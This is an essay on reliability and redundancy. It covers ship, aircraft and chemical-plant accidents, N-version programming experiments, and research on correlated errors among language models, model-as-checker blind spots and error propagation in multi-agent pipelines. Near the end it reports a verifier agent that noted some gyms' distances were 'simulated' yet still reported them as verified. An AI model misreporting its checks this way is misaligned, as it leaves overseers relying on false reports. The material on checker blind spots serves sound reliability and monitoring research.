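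TAIC judged it very likely (a probability above 90% on its scale) that replacing the joints every two years would have prevented the incident. This is the best evidence among the five cases for improving the weakest component first, because analysts had identified the part and the consequence of its failure 16 years earlier, and the remedy was routine maintenance. The incident also fits Perrow's definition of a component failure accident, since the failure followed an already documented path. But a new joint on one engine would not have been a complete remedy, because the operator had missed the two-year limit for the cooling system's joints generally. Interislander (2023) admitted that it had not followed its own replacement process.

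### The Dali: one wire and an unprotected bridge

At about 1.29 a.m. on 26 March 2024, the container ship Dali struck a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore after losing power. Much of the bridge collapsed, and six members of a road maintenance crew died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the power loss to a loose wire. NTSB's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025) explains that a label wrapped around the end of the wire had kept it from going fully into its socket. According to WorkBoat, the connection had been bad since the ship was built a decade earlier.

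When the wire came loose, a circuit breaker opened and cut power to the pumps for the steering and the engine's cooling water. The main engine then shut down automatically because the water pressure was low. This protection worked as intended and met the classification rules in force when the shipyard built the Dali. The NTSB recommended removing the automatic shutdown from the operator's other ships with the same engine. Leveson's theory explains this part of the accident better than a list of failed components does, because the shutdown protected the engine as designed but endangered a ship heading for a bridge.

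Several other arrangements made recovery slower:

- The crew had set the transformer's breakers to manual, so the first blackout lasted 58 seconds. The automatic setting would have restored power in 10.
- Two diesel generators were getting their fuel from a pump meant for cleaning pipes, which had no backup and did not restart after a blackout. They ran short of fuel, and the ship lost power a second time.
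- The emergency generator took 70 seconds to connect, although international rules allow 45.

The NTSB did not consider any of these a cause of the first blackout. It found that the automatic setting would have given the crew more time, but not that the extra time would have saved the bridge.

On land, police stopped the traffic, and the last vehicles left the bridge about 48 seconds before the impact. Nobody warned the road crew. The NTSB thought the workers might have been able to drive to a part of the bridge that stayed up if they had been warned when the police were. The Maryland Transportation Authority, which owned the bridge, had never done the recommended assessment of the bridge's vulnerability to ship collisions. The NTSB calculated that the risk of collapse was almost 30 times the accepted threshold.

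The wire was therefore enough to disable the ship, but the deaths also depended on a vulnerable bridge and a missing warning. A properly fitted wire would have prevented the accident, but it would have made almost no difference to the bridge's overall risk, which came from all the large ships that passed under it. Protecting the piers was the better investment for the bridge's owner because it would also have helped against ships with broken rudders or mistaken pilots. However, CBS News' *Loose wire on ship may have led to Baltimore Key Bridge collision* reports that the authority that owned the bridge still blamed the collapse solely on the Dali after the findings came out.

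### The 737 MAX: a hazard rated too low

The Boeing 737 MAX had a control function called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down if a sensor showed the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. The aircraft carried two of these angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. On 29 October 2018, a wrongly calibrated sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, a false sensor reading activated MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and another 157 people died.

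The pilots were supposed to be the barrier, since they could switch off the motor that MCAS used. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a crew with the same faulty sensor did so and landed safely. But that crew did not fully describe the problem in the maintenance log, and Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. The false reading that activated MCAS also set off a stall warning and made the speed and altitude displays disagree, which made the problem harder for the pilots to recognise. The Ethiopian crew did switch off the motor, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the stabiliser by hand. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

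Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee listed nine contributing factors in its final report (2019) on the Lion Air crash. It found that Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond were consistent with industry guidance but wrong. Boeing had used those assumptions to rate an unwanted MCAS command as a "major" hazard, two grades below "catastrophic". American rules do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophic condition, so a catastrophic rating would have ruled out a design that relied on one sensor. The design met all certification requirements under the lower rating.

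Replacing the faulty sensor would have saved Flight 610, but a faulty sensor on any other 737 MAX could have caused the same emergency. Boeing's redesign compares the two sensors and blocks MCAS if their readings disagree. It also lets MCAS act only once for each high reading and limits how far it can move the stabiliser. A sensor failure now disables MCAS, which the aircraft can fly without, although the individual sensors are no more reliable than before.

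### UPS Flight 2976: a bearing that two supports shared

On 4 November 2025 the left engine of a UPS MD-11 cargo aircraft tore away from the wing during take-off at Louisville, Kentucky. The crash killed the three pilots and 12 people on the ground. The NTSB has not yet announced a probable cause. Its inquiry was still open at the first anniversary, according to LEX18's *Louisville marks one year since deadly UPS flight crash that killed 15*. Any account of the causes is therefore provisional, but the physical evidence is detailed.

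The rear of each engine mount hung from two metal lugs, with a single spherical bearing inside them. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update* reports that fatigue cracks had spread around the whole circumference of the bearing's outer ring, which had broken in two. Both lugs had also fractured. Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026) explains that Boeing, which took over the design when it bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997, had concluded that one lug would hold if the other broke. On that reasoning, the lugs were a parallel system. But they shared a bearing, and when its ring broke, the load on both lugs changed, so a common cause defeated the redundancy.

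The original analysis of the mount had classed the lugs, but not the bearing, as principal structural elements, which are parts whose failure could destroy the aircraft. Under a standard that gives each component the level of the hazards it can cause, a bearing that can break both lugs would have needed the same scrutiny as the lugs. A systems safety engineer writes in AVweb that engineers easily accept such classifications from an older design without rechecking them. The engineer says the lugs had the lower classification too, but Aviation Week reports that Boeing included them in a 2014 request about 104 principal structural elements.

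The classification weakened each of the later barriers. In September 2007 a mechanic found a broken ring and a cracked lug on an aircraft with only 6,058 flight cycles (one take-off and landing each). Boeing's safety board decided that this was not a safety issue, reasoning that a failed bearing would not make the joint fail. Boeing redesigned the bearing and told airlines about it in a service letter, a format usually meant for routine information. Boeing did not mention the cracked lug in that letter, or any lug damage in a 2011 update. UPS read both letters and saw no need to act. Funk (2026), in *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed*, reports that UPS blames Boeing's assurance for this, and that Boeing has acknowledged misjudging the risks.

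In its 2014 request, Boeing asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to let airlines wait until 29,260 cycles, rather than 19,900, to begin detailed inspections of the lugs. The FAA agreed. The aircraft that crashed had flown 21,043 cycles, according to FreightWaves' *NTSB links fatigue cracks to fatal crash of UPS cargo jet*. Under the old limit, its first detailed inspection would have come due 1,143 cycles before the crash. Nobody can be sure that the inspection would have revealed the cracks in time, but under the new limit it was not yet required.

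A sound bearing would probably have prevented the crash, so this case also supports looking for a weak component. But an engineer who ranked the components by their official importance would have missed the bearing. The same is true of the 737 MAX, where a sensor of ordinary reliability became dangerous because of how MCAS used its readings. In both cases the manufacturer knew the part could fail but was wrong about the consequences. Better data on how often bearings break would not have corrected that mistake. Someone had to trace how a broken bearing would affect the lugs, which is the kind of interaction Perrow and Leveson ask analysts to examine.

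### Shell Monaca: eleven controls with one weakness

On 4 June 2025 a furnace exploded at a Shell plastics plant in Monaca, Pennsylvania. Fifteen workers evacuated and none were seriously injured, but the explosion caused about $95 million in damage. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) released its final report on 16 September 2026. According to the trade magazine Chemical Processing, the CSB found that two motor-operated valves, which isolated the furnace from the rest of the plant, had opened by mistake at the same time. Flammable gas flowed backwards into the furnace and reached the lit pilot flames.

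Shell's own hazard analyses had identified backflow as potentially fatal. Engineered controls that could have prevented it were available, but the plant had not configured them to work while the furnace was isolated in this way. Shell relied instead on eleven administrative controls, which were rules and procedures that workers and managers had to follow. On the day of the explosion, the plant gave the task to an engineer who had never done it before and had limited knowledge of the process. The control screen showed three nearly identical valves, with labels that differed mainly in the last digit.

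All eleven barriers depended on people following procedures, so one problem could defeat them all. Suppose, for illustration, that each barrier failed one time in ten. If the failures were independent, all eleven would fail together only once in 100 billion occasions. But if one occasion in 100 combined an unprepared worker with a confusing screen, and that was enough to defeat every control, they would all fail about once in 100 occasions. The number of barriers matters little when they share a weakness. The two valves may have had the same problem. If either valve alone could have held back the gas, they backed each other up only until a single mistake opened both.

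A clearer screen or a more experienced engineer might well have prevented the explosion, but someone could still have opened the valves for another reason. The CSB therefore asked Shell for an engineered control that stops backflow in every mode of operation. An automatic block would add a barrier that doesn't depend on anyone reading a label correctly. The CSB's *Shell Polymers Furnace Explosion and Fire* (2026) also recommends that the company look for other hazards that it addresses only with administrative controls.

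The Monaca accident fits neither Perrow's theory nor a simple search for the weakest component very well. The plant's analysts had foreseen the path to the accident, so it was not a system accident in Perrow's sense. But the engineer, the screen and the procedures were each only moderately unreliable, and improving any one of them would have left the others open to the same kind of mistake.

### What accident reports leave out

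Five accidents chosen to illustrate a point can't show how common each kind of accident is. Even a complete collection of accident reports would be a biased sample, because it would contain only the failures that got past every barrier. Suppose a part fails 1,000 times and barriers stop 999 of those failures. The reports would describe only the remaining failure and the several barriers that didn't stop it, so a reader might conclude that barriers seldom work.

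The MD-11 bearing is a rare case in which failures that did not cause a crash are also on record. NTSB investigators found ten other failures of the bearing in service. Airlines and repair firms had reported seven of them to Boeing and four to the FAA, according to Aviation Week. Only two were reported to both, and one was reported to neither. After the crash, UPS inspected its 26 aircraft and found broken rings on three more. In total, at least 13 bearings had broken but not caused a crash by the time they were found.

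Before November 2025, that record was only weak evidence that the bearing was not critical. If the failures are treated as independent trials, ten without a crash are compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to a 26% chance that the next one will cause a crash. For the seven failures that Boeing knew about, the limit is 35%. A component whose failure could kill everyone on board one time in four is plainly critical, so only an analysis of the joint itself could have justified the lower classification.

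Hindsight also distorts the evidence. Cook points out that people who know how events turned out think the warnings should have been more obvious to those involved than they were. The 2007 report of a cracked lug looks alarming now, but Boeing submits about 4,000 safety reports to the FAA each year, of which only 50 to 100 lead to a mandatory order, and its engineers had to pick out the dangerous ones without knowing which aircraft would crash. On the Dali, investigators knew that a breaker had opened without warning and still needed a month to find the loose wire, according to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB* (2025). An inspector before the accident would have had thousands of wires to check and no reason to suspect that one, although the NTSB thinks thermal imaging might have revealed it.

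After an accident, people also tend to look for a single culprit. American investigators must state a "probable cause", and headline writers tend to keep only the first part of the statement. For the Dali, the NTSB named the loose wire as the cause and listed the unprotected bridge and the missing warning to the workers as contributing factors. The headline on WorkBoat's article called the wire the root cause of the collapse. A party that could be liable for damages also has a reason to emphasise causes that were someone else's responsibility.

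The opposite bias favors Cook's claim that catastrophes need several failures. An investigator can make any accident look like a combination of many failures by counting each barrier that someone might have installed but didn't. Longer inquiries are likely to list more contributing factors. The claim is testable only if someone lists the barriers before the accident, as engineers do when they draw a fault tree.

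Written predictions are therefore more convincing than explanations after the event. Interislander's 2007 analysis and Shell's hazard studies both described how the accident could happen before it did, and neither company acted fully on the warning. But these documents are still a selected sample. Most hazard analyses list many possible disasters that never occur, and nobody publishes reports on the joints that crews replaced in time.

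## Whether duplicate components fail independently

Redundancy can make a system more reliable than its worst component, but how much more depends on how often the components fail together. Researchers tested the assumption of independent failure on human programmers in the 1980s and more recently on language models.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In N-version programming, an idea from the 1970s, several people or teams write separate programs from one specification, and a voter takes the majority output. The method relies on the belief that people who work separately make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested that belief statistically in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

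Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California at Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to work out 15 conditions from simulated radar echoes, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and then decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Before entering the experiment, each program had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million more random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

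Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the cases. Given their individual failure rates, two or more programs would have failed on the same case about 126 times if failures were independent. This happened 1,255 times, and in two cases eight programs failed at once. One Virginia program failed 2,297 times and one Irvine program 936 times. By chance they would have failed together on about two cases, but they did so on 325. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, and the excess was too large to plausibly be chance.

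The researchers found 45 faults, about half of which involved more than one program, and did not think the specification had caused them. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer also forgot a case when checking whether three points lie on a line. The other two points can be on the same side of the first or on opposite sides, and these programmers allowed for only one possibility. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases.

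Voting still helped a great deal. A single program failed on about one case in 1,400, and a majority vote of three failed on about one in 25,000 on average. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one in a million. Reliability also varied widely among the three-program systems. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that some of them were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

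### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avižienis of UCLA, who had championed N-version programming, led the criticism. He and his former students blamed the result on classroom programmers and a casual development process. They pointed to a UCLA study in which teams wrote six programs in six languages under stricter rules. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, only two of which were identical.

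In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson mainly argued that programs can fail on the same input without containing the same fault. In their experiment, seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of two programs had often made both fail on the same input. The UCLA study had counted identical faults but had not reported how often the programs failed together, so it could not show that their failures were independent. Knight and Leveson also noted that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. They thought the 64-page UCLA specification prescribed so much of the design that the six programs had little room to differ.

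A larger study led by NASA gave stronger evidence against independence. It used 20 programs from four universities and a development method close to UCLA's, and one of the critics, John Kelly, took part. However, the programs in all these experiments were small and students wrote most of them, so the results give little indication of how much overlap to expect between professional teams on a large system. Experience may not reduce the overlap much, since the most experienced real-time programmer in the 1986 experiment wrote a program that shared several faults with others.

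### Why separately written programs fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown why programs should be expected to fail on the same inputs even when their programmers never communicate. Their model starts from all the programs that people might write for a given specification. The difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), is the share of those programs that fail on it.

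Now pick two programs at random, without letting the choice of one affect the other. On a particular input x, each fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². Users supply many different inputs, so the overall chance that both fail is the average of θ(x)² over those inputs. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so

P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

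The first term is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The variance is zero if every input is equally difficult and positive otherwise. So when difficulty varies, two separately written programs will on average fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose two programs are developed without copied work or shared tools. Half of a company's crossing layouts are easy and half are hard, and each program fails with probability 0.01 on an easy layout and 0.19 on a hard one, or 10% of the time overall. If the programs failed independently, both would fail 1% of the time. But both fail with probability 0.0001 on easy layouts and 0.0361 on hard ones, which averages 1.81%. When the first program fails, the layout is hard in 95% of cases, which raises the second program's chance of failing from 10% to about 18%.

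With more versions, the difference can be much larger. Eckhardt and Lee imagined a population of programs that each handle 99% of inputs correctly, where no input causes more than a tenth of them to fail. A majority vote of five would be about 100 times as reliable as one program, but if the programs failed independently, it would be more than 100,000 times as reliable. Getting below one failure in a billion would take 17 versions instead of five.

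The same reasoning applies to hardware. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (1996) gives the example of two emergency cooling pumps. If the first fails to start, conditions are probably hard on pumps, so the second is more likely to fail as well.

Eckhardt and Lee's result concerns averages over many possible pairs, so a particular pair may fail on entirely different inputs. The model also doesn't help an engineer predict the reliability of a particular system, because measuring θ(x) would take many separately written programs, which nobody could afford in 1985. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have since made programs so cheap to write that people have begun to experiment with many implementations of one specification. A company could generate a hundred crossing programs and count how many fail on each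 test layout, although programs from a single model would show only which layouts are difficult for that model.

### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that every version comes from the same population of programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, asked what happens if a manager makes the teams work in different ways, for example with different programming languages or test procedures. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and

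P(both fail) = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Suppose method A fails on 1% of single-track layouts and 19% of two-track layouts, method B does the reverse, and the two layouts are equally common. Each method still fails on 10% of jobs overall, but both fail on only 0.19%, about a fifth of the 1% expected if they failed independently. The covariance is negative here because the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other.

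Using different methods does not guarantee this. Two programming languages may leave the difficult geometry just as difficult, and then θ_A and θ_B rise and fall together. Littlewood and Miller found the best way to divide methods among the versions for some systems that need only one working version, but they found no comparably simple rule for systems that need two of three versions to work. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability the most critical systems require.

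Aircraft makers have made different choices about whether to develop several versions of the same software. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Airbus required different methods for the separate versions of the A320's flight control software. Boeing decided against separate software versions for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. That communication is an important defence against mistakes in the requirements, and every version would have shared those mistakes.

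### How often language models make the same mistake

Language models may not fail independently, even when they come from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard. When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

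When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they came from the same company, shared an underlying architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for these shared features. The size of each effect depended on the data. On Helm, agreement was about two percentage points higher for models from the same company, and it rose by more than five points with a typical step up in one model's accuracy. On the Hugging Face data, a shared company or architecture mattered more than accuracy. One pair on Helm, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

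Some of this agreement may come from the test rather than the models. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even people answering independently would choose the same one more often than if they guessed at random. If the answer key is wrong, good models that agree on the right answer will be scored as sharing a mistake, which could explain part of the link with accuracy. The study also leaves open how often two models are wrong on the same question. When both are wrong, neither provides a correct answer, and comparing them reveals the error only if their answers differ.

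### The limit set by joint failure

A system with several models can send each question to one of them, take a vote, or try a cheap model first and a stronger one if the first seems unsure. In all these schemes the final answer is one that some member gave. Let J be the share of questions on which every member is wrong. On those questions, any answer the scheme could select is wrong, so

accuracy ≤ 1 − J.

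Chen (2026) proved this limit in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* and measured J, the share of questions that every model gets wrong, for 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics questions, so J was 5.2% (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%). The best model scored 83.6%, and a selector that always picked a correct answer when any model gave one would have scored 94.8%. On 63 hard programming problems, all 18 models tested failed on five, or 7.9%. Stronger models released since the June 2026 study would probably lower these joint failure rates, but the limit holds for any set of models. It doesn't apply to systems that compose a new answer from the models' attempts or use an outside tool.

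Question format made a large difference. In multiple-choice form, each of 79 graduate-level science questions was answered correctly by at least one model. When Chen removed the options and asked for written answers, every model failed on ten of those questions (12.7%). With four options and dozens of models, at least one model will often guess correctly, so multiple-choice tests can make J look much too small. A panel of five language models graded the written answers, and those models may also have shared mistakes.

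A low J leaves room for improvement but doesn't show how to achieve it. On an easier mix of questions, the best of 15 models scored 92.3%, and a perfect selector would have scored 96.7%. Chen tried four ways of predicting which model to ask. The best closed about 9% of that gap, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and a language model asked to choose picked the strongest model every time. Voting among three models was less accurate on average than using the best of the three, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. Diversity did help among models of similar accuracy, where combining answers from three of them beat combining three answers from the best model by 2.7 percentage points on average.

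### Why pairwise correlation is not enough

Developers often judge the diversity of a set of models by the average correlation between the errors of each pair. This correlation and the models' error rates are enough to calculate how often all of them fail together when there are two models, but not when there are three or more. The table shows two sets of three models, each tested on 100 questions.

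| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by each model | 20 | 20 |
| Questions that any given pair both get wrong | 8 | 8 |
| Questions that exactly two models get wrong | 0 | 24 |
| Questions that all three get wrong | 8 | 0 |
| Best possible selector | 92% | 100% |
| Majority vote, if wrong answers match | 92% | 76% |

The correlation between every pair of models is 0.25 in both sets. In set A, all three models are wrong on the same eight questions, and no two are wrong together on any other. In set B, each pair is wrong together on a different eight questions, so at least one model is right on every question. A perfect selector would do better with set B, but a majority vote would do worse, because two wrong models would outvote the right one on 24 questions. Pairwise figures can't distinguish the two sets, as Chen proved in general for three or more models.

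Chen fitted a standard statistical model to the overlap between every pair of the 67 language models. It predicted that all 67 would fail on 2.3% of the mathematics questions, but the observed figure was more than twice that. A simpler version of the statistical model was accurate for pairs but became steadily less accurate as Chen added language models.

A small group of questions that every model gets wrong would produce this pattern. Suppose all models fail on the same 5% of questions, and each fails independently on 10% of the rest. Two models would then both fail on 5.95% of questions, and ten would all fail on almost exactly 5%. Faulty answer keys could also create such a group, and 17 questions are not many to draw conclusions from. But anyone with a set of graded questions can count the ones that every model gets wrong, and use that count to work out the most a selection scheme could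 gain before building it.

### Fifteen models on Colombian law

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues concluded that better models or access to legal sources would improve reliability, but consensus would not.

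The vote was more accurate than the average model, which was right only about 75% of the time. If the 15 models had made independent errors, the vote would have been right about 98% of the time. Shared errors removed more than half of that potential gain, and the vote did not beat the best model. A user who doesn't know which model is best would still do better with the vote than with a model chosen at random.

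Fifteen models picking at random from four options would include at least one right answer on 1 − 0.75¹⁵, or 98.7%, of the questions. Manrique and colleagues therefore read too much into the 98.4% when they take it to mean that the models collectively know the answer. Many of the right answers could be lucky guesses, which no selector could reliably tell from knowledge. When the models had to write their own answers to other questions, none scored above 0.45 for correctness on a scale from 0 to 1.

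The five questions that every model got wrong also show that joint failures can have causes outside the models. One asked about a document that was missing from the prompt, which a sixteenth model would also have lacked. Another was ambiguous, and a third concerned a disputed legal doctrine. In the other two, the right option was "both" or "none", which the models tended to avoid.

### One model as another's checker

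Kim and colleagues also studied models that grade others by comparing their answers with their own. Such a judge approves a wrong answer whenever it has made the same mistake. On Helm, each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company. It underestimated stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were wrong.

Correlated errors lower a checker's detection coverage. Suppose a model and its checker each get 10% of answers wrong, and the checker approves only answers that match its own. If their errors were independent and each question had three equally likely wrong answers, the checker would approve about 3% of the model's errors. Now suppose difficulty varies as in the crossing example, so the checker is wrong on 18% of the questions the model gets wrong, and the two give the same wrong answer in 60% of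 those cases. The checker then approves about 11% of the model's errors, more than three times as many, although both models are as accurate as before.

A weaker checker can miss more of the model's errors than a strong one, even if its mistakes are more unusual. A strong checker that is wrong on 10% of the model's errors, and agrees with the model on 80% of those, misses 8%. A weak one that is wrong on 30%, and agrees on half of those, misses 15%. The company should therefore judge a checker by the share of the model's errors it catches, rather than by its own accuracy or who made it. Littlewood and Miller's result also favours a checker that works differently, such as one that runs the crossing code against simulated trains instead of reading it, but the company still has to measure whether its blind spots really differ. If the company adds a second checker, it must count the errors that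 get past both, because that number can't be calculated from the overlap between each pair of the three components.

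## Whether later stages of an AI pipeline catch earlier errors

The ordinary stages of a toolchain might catch errors too, as a checker is meant to. The model that writes the crossing code could detect that the specification calls for lowering the gates too late, and write code with the correct timing. If later stages often did this, an AI toolchain would not be a pure series system, and its worst stage would not necessarily limit how far the whole can be trusted.

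### Introducing, correcting and passing on errors

Suppose that a stage with correct input produces a wrong output with probability a. If its input already contains an error, the stage corrects it with probability c and passes it on with probability 1 − c. The chance eᵢ that the output of stage i is wrong is then

eᵢ = a(1 − eᵢ₋₁) + (1 − c)eᵢ₋₁.

If c is 0, no stage corrects anything and the formula reduces to Lusser's law. If c is positive, the error rate in a long chain of identical stages levels off at a/(a + c). The table shows the reliability of chains in which each stage introduces errors 5% of the time.

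| Chance that a stage corrects an inherited error | 10 stages | 100 stages |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.599 | 0.006 |
| 5% | 0.674 | 0.500 |
| 20% | 0.811 | 0.800 |
| 50% | 0.909 | 0.909 |
| 90% | 0.947 | 0.947 |

Correcting one inherited error in 20 helps only a little over ten stages, but over a hundred it turns a chain that almost never works into one that works half the time. Raising the correction rate from 50% to 90% adds less than four percentage points to the chain's success rate, because no later stage can correct errors introduced by the last one. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) uses a recurrence of the same form to describe chains of language models. Correction would also make success fall more slowly with task length than Lusser's law predicts, but the data on long agent tasks cannot show whether this happens.

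The order of stages matters when they correct errors. For example, a four-stage chain might have one poor stage that introduces an error half the time and three that do so 5% of the time. Without correction, the chain's reliability is 0.43 wherever the poor stage is. If every stage corrects half the errors it inherits, reliability rises to 0.87 with the poor stage first, well above that stage's own 0.50, but only to 0.50 with the poor stage last.

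A later stage can also introduce errors. Suppose a reviewing model corrects 30% of the wrong answers it receives but changes 3% of the right ones to wrong. If 20% of the answers were wrong to begin with, the review lowers that to 16.4%, but if only 5% were wrong, it raises that to 6.4%. The break-even point is again a/(a + c), or about 9% here. A company that improves its first model may therefore have to improve or remove the reviewer. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise separates three outcomes of a handoff: the receiving agent adopts an error, corrects it, or replaces a correct answer with a wrong one.

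The correction rate depends heavily on the information a stage receives. At the crossing, a code model that receives only the specification has almost no way to detect that the specification misstates the rules. Suppose the company also gives the model the original requirements, and the model repairs 60% of faulty specifications before writing code. The toolchain's reliability then rises from 0.855 to 0.882, as if the specification model's reliability had risen from 0.95 to 0.98. The gain will be smaller if the two models tend to misread the same sentences.

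### Unused evidence in failed runs

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (November 2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, in which several language models with different roles work on one task. For each run, they recorded the earliest error whose consequences reached the final failure and how the agents responded to it.

In the 88 runs from the larger of the two collections studied, the median error entered 18% of the way through. Most errors were bad decisions or invented facts. In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven of those runs. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input and no agent mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but continued anyway. For example, one verifier noted that some gyms' distances were "simulated" and still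 reported those gyms as verified.

An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs (31%). Agents responded to trouble in 34 runs, usually by trying again or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the error and only four partly removed it. A new plan typically changed the next action but kept the mistaken belief behind it, so the same trouble returned in another form. Wang and colleagues judged that returning to a saved state from just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop, so the agents would have repeated it.

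These figures do not measure how often agents catch errors, because the study covered only failed runs. The finding that no response removed the error also follows largely from the study's method, which was to find an error that had survived long enough to cause the failure. However, in 11 runs, human labellers had blamed an earlier step than the study did, and in most of these the earlier step was a real mistake that the agents repaired before a different one led to the failure.

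The annotation is another weakness, because Claude, Anthropic's language model, filled in the record for each run according to written rules, and no human annotated the same fields. Claude placed the start of the error within one step of the human labellers' decisive step in 59% of the 88 runs, although the labellers had answered a slightly different question. The counts of unused evidence have no such outside check.

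### How a wrong message changes a right answer

Measuring how often a later stage corrects earlier errors requires comparing its output with what it would have produced without the earlier stage. In September 2026, Gong, Zhang and colleagues made this comparison in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, using a chain of two models. The first model wrote a draft answer, and the second gave the final answer after receiving the draft and all the evidence it needed, such as the relevant passages or a description of a database. The second model also answered every question without seeing the draft. The experiment tested five models in the second position on five sets of questions, covering database queries, reading comprehension and questions that require facts from several documents.

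Of the 2,667 items the receivers could answer correctly without help, they got 297 (11.1%) wrong after seeing the draft. The rate reached 32% for one combination of model and question set. Among the reversals where the draft's correctness was known, 90% followed a wrong draft. Gong and colleagues examined 82 reversals in detail, and in 77 of them the receiver had adopted the draft's specific wrong answer.

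The database task gives a direct estimate of the correction rate. The first model, GPT-4o mini, wrote a wrong query for 92 of 150 questions. A second copy of GPT-4o mini, given those queries as drafts, corrected only six of them, a rate of 6.5%. Without the drafts, it got 17 of the same 92 questions right, so it had the information to correct almost three times as many errors as it did.

Several obvious remedies failed. Labelling drafts as unverified tool output barely changed how often receivers followed wrong ones, and explicitly telling receivers to put the evidence first made no difference. Letting the receiver answer before it saw the draft did not help. Step-by-step reasoning helped some models and made others worse. In many of the reasoning records, the receiver cited the correct evidence and then gave the draft's wrong answer.

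Drafts also helped receivers answer some questions they would otherwise have missed. Across all questions, these gains nearly offset the losses, and seeing the draft changed accuracy by −0.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4.1 to +3.3). For one question set, a stronger model, Kimi K2.6, wrote the drafts. Its drafts with wrong conclusions lowered the receiver's accuracy by 23 points on questions the receiver could solve alone, but raised it by 19 points on the others. The reasoning in those drafts often contained the right answer.

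This makes it risky to discard suspicious drafts. On the database task, removing a wrong draft raised accuracy by about 11 points, and removing a right one lowered it by about 21. An error detector would therefore have to be right in at least 66% of its alarms to do more good than harm. On another question set, where removing wrong drafts gained very little, the threshold was 94%. Telling the receiver where the draft was wrong worked better than a general warning, but that requires a way to locate the error first.

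The experiment covers only one handoff and short answers that are easy to mark. The evidence was always complete and correct, which is rarely true in practice. Better first models produced fewer wrong drafts, but receivers still abandoned correct answers when a draft was wrong.

### Planted errors in a four-stage chain

Singh and Pawar (*The Hallucination Snowball*, 2026) planted errors in a chain of four agents that wrote financial reports. The first agent, a researcher, extracted figures from company filings. An analyst then calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned these into prose, and a reviewer checked the result for consistency. Each agent saw only the previous agent's text. After the first stage, a program altered 346 figures across 140 questions, changing most amounts by 15% to 40%.

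When every agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash and nothing checked the handoffs, 60.7% of the planted errors reached the final report. The analyst removed about 5% of the errors that reached it, the writer 29% and the reviewer 8%. The reviewer was the only agent whose job was to find mistakes, but it had no access to the filings. Singh and Pawar report a correction rate of 26.6%, so some of the errors that didn't reach the final report probably disappeared because the writer left the figures out.

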